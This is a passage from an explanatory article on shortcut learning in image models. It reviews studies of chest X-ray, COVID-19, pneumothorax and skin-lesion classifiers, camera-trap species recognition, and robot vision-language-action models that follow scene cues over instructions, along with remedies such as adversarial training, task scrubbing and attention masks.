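
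Training at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

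One remedy is to make a known cue harder for the model to use. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier whose output did not depend on whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. It did better than an ordinary classifier on images from an outside hospital, which supports the view that the ordinary classifier had relied on the direction. The method only deals with cues that somebody has already identified.

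### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a collection. Its 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the sources always matched the label, so the collection had no conflict images.

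The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so cases with no visible signs don't fully explain the loss.

Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image by more, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by as much. These figures come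 from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can have an enormous effect, but not that it decides every case.

Patient position also affected the model's predictions. The shoulders tended to reach the top of the picture in the positive images but sat slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders in one negative image to the top corners raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold.

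When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images instead, the network again did well on images from its own source and badly on those from the other, although they had expected a collection from one region to be safer. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at a different time, so the network could have learned similar shortcuts.

They also found that an outside test can miss a shortcut. The difference in patient position appeared in both collections, so a network relying on it would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. They concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the two findings rather than measuring it directly.

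The problem may extend to CT scans, which researchers also combined from different sources. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset, though the drop alone doesn't show which cue, if any, the model relied on.

### The chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be life-threatening until doctors treat it, commonly by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images to recognise 14 chest conditions. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set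 and found a visible drain in 80% of them.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

The network was therefore worse at finding the patients without drains, who still needed treatment. Of the images it flagged, 60% were correct in this group, compared with 90% in the group with drains.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all of them used the same healthy images for comparison, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The comparison images probably differed between the groups, so the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain.

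The drain shows that a network can follow a small cue over a larger one, even though the experiments on object size might suggest otherwise. When an X-ray showing 400 millimetres of the body is shrunk to 224 pixels, a tube 8 millimetres wide is between four and five pixels wide. The air around a collapsed lung can cover a much larger area, but it may show up only as a faint edge and a slightly darker region. The tube has a crisp outline, looks much the same in every patient and appears in most of the positive images. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, it is predictive and, despite its size, highly available. The markers in the COVID-19 images are another such cue. A network could also learn to rely on a small core cue, such as a stethoscope, if it were distinct enough and predicted the label better than the competing cues.

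This explanation is likely but not proven, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't erase the drains or add drains to healthy chests. Collapsed lungs without drains may also be harder to see, or more of them may be mislabeled. Editing the drains out of the images would separate these explanations. The same paper shows that subtlety can matter by itself, since a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no shortcut identified.

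The radiologist's review of the errors exposed the fault. Testing at another hospital might have missed it, since doctors elsewhere use drains too. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model that detects chest drains could generalise well and still fail in an emergency department. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which grouped pneumothorax images for which the network had computed similar internal numbers. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. A person still has to look at the groups and recognise the drain, and the search worked less well on X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders.

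### Ink on photographs of skin

Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole they plan to remove, so ink can predict melanoma in a collection of clinical photographs. A ruler can too, if doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them. *Intrinsic Bias Identification on Medical Image Datasets* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that lists ink and patches on the skin among seven possible sources of bias in skin lesion detection.

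Hinns and Martens cite two studies from 2019. Pfau and colleagues measured the average heat on ink in heatmaps. Hinns and Martens point out that this number means little alone, and that knowing whether the ink received more heat than the mole would be more informative. Winkler and colleagues tested the effect of ink directly by photographing the same moles with and without surgical ink. With ink, the network gave higher melanoma scores and more false alarms for harmless moles. Because the mole stayed the same, this is good evidence that the ink itself changed the answer, though it doesn't show which training photographs were responsible.

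### Products, research models and newer models

The network that Winkler and colleagues tested was approved as a medical device in Europe. The other medical models described here were built for research, and the papers don't report that their errors affected any patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that doctors probably used the COVID-19 models rarely or never, since they mostly diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests. At least one, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

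These cases can't show how common the fault is. Researchers tend to examine a model closely when they already suspect a problem, and a striking failure is easier to publish than a check that finds nothing wrong. Even Zech and colleagues, who made five comparisons between a network's performance at its own hospitals and at an outside one, found it clearly worse outside in only three. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of models in advance and test each for the same faults.

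A fall in accuracy at a new site isn't enough to show that a model learned a shortcut. Zhang, Ding and colleagues mention a model for detecting disease at the roots of teeth that had an F1 score of 54.1% on German X-rays and 32.7% on Indian ones. A shortcut could explain the gap, but so could different equipment or different kinds of disease.

Newer models trained on images from many hospitals can still have this problem, because adding hospitals helps only if it weakens the link between hospital and disease. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, pooling two hospitals with different disease rates created that link. Dack and Dai found in 2025 that a network could identify the source of chest X-rays almost perfectly even after cropping, so the images still contain cues that a model could use as shortcuts.

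Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. These tests could have missed other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, notes that collecting less biased data can reduce shortcut learning, while adding more data does not necessarily prevent it.

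*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that recent models can have good average accuracy and still fail on a particular diagnosis. The main result also held on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so unreliable labels are a less likely explanation. But the study compared performance between diagnoses, and did not compare hospitals or test the models with cues removed. Neither it nor the 2025 study establishes whether training on many sites has made hospital shortcuts less common.

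### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists use camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal sets them off, so every picture from a given camera has nearly the same background. If one camera is beside a path that coyotes use and another is beside a rabbit warren, the background predicts the species.

In the 2018 paper that included the example of cows on a beach, Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained recognition systems on pictures from some wildlife cameras, then tested them on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from cameras at other locations. The systems did very well at the familiar locations but poorly at the new ones, especially at naming the species. Randomly splitting the pictures between training and testing would have hidden this difference.

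Comparing results between camera locations measures the failure a user would encounter, but light, camera angle and the mix of species differ between locations as well as the background. Pasting the same animal onto backgrounds from several cameras would show how much the background contributes to the failure.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations, often recording one task at a time. If they move the camera or clear the table between tasks, the model can identify the task from the images without using the instruction.

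In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) planted such cues in a simulator by giving each of two tasks its own camera angle during training. They then swapped the angles. A model called π₀ succeeded in 70% of attempts with the usual pairing, but after the swap it never completed the instructed task and attempted the other one 99% of the time. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never attempted the wrong task, but its success rate still fell from 62% to 10% after the swap. A model can therefore fail in an unfamiliar scene without following the camera-angle shortcut.

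They repeated the test with a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup was purple when the instruction said left and green when it said right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. The table compares SmolVLA with a variant, SmolVLA-V1, built on an older vision-language model.

| Cue in training | Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, swapped | Followed the cue, swapped |
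|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two models in the last two rows were indistinguishable with the usual pairing. Both had the same demonstrations, so the collection made the shortcut available but didn't determine how much a model relied on it. The towel strengthened the effect, perhaps because it was large or because it added a second cue. The researchers trained each model only once per condition on the real robot, so some differences may be due to chance in training.

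Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to predict the task from the image, and trains the visual part of the model to make that prediction fail. The image features that could identify the task keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. In the towel test, success after the swap rose to 92.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1. In the simulator, π₀ stopped following the camera angle and completed 48% of the instructed tasks. The method was less reliable for π₀.₅, a later model. One of its three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and the model's average success with the usual pairing fell from 66% to 45%.

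After scrubbing, a linear classifier could still identify the task from the image features. The models represented the shortcut but relied on it less, like the hair-colour network that still represented gender.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses masks that mark the relevant objects and the robot. During training, the model still receives the full image, but a penalty pushes its attention towards the marked regions. After training, the robot runs on ordinary images without the masks.

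They tested π₀.₅ on five real tasks, with 30 attempts per task in each condition. In familiar scenes, average success was 60% with ordinary training and 69% with the masks. When they added distractions, such as spare furniture parts on the table, it fell to 27% with ordinary training and 53% with the masks. The gain was large for assembling a drawer (30% to 67%) but small enough to be due to chance for folding cloth (47% to 57%).

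The penalty made the robot more dependable, whereas most of the heatmap penalties tested by Dembinsky and colleagues did not have that effect. The results don't establish that it removed a particular shortcut, because an unfamiliar object can confuse a model that never relied on the background. The clearest link to the demonstrations is in a task where the robot put clothes in a cabinet whose right-hand door had been closed in every demonstration. With the door closed, the robot succeeded 63% of the time after ordinary training and 70% after training with the masks. When the researchers opened the door, those rates fell to 23% and 53%. Recording some demonstrations with the door open would have removed that regularity from the training set.
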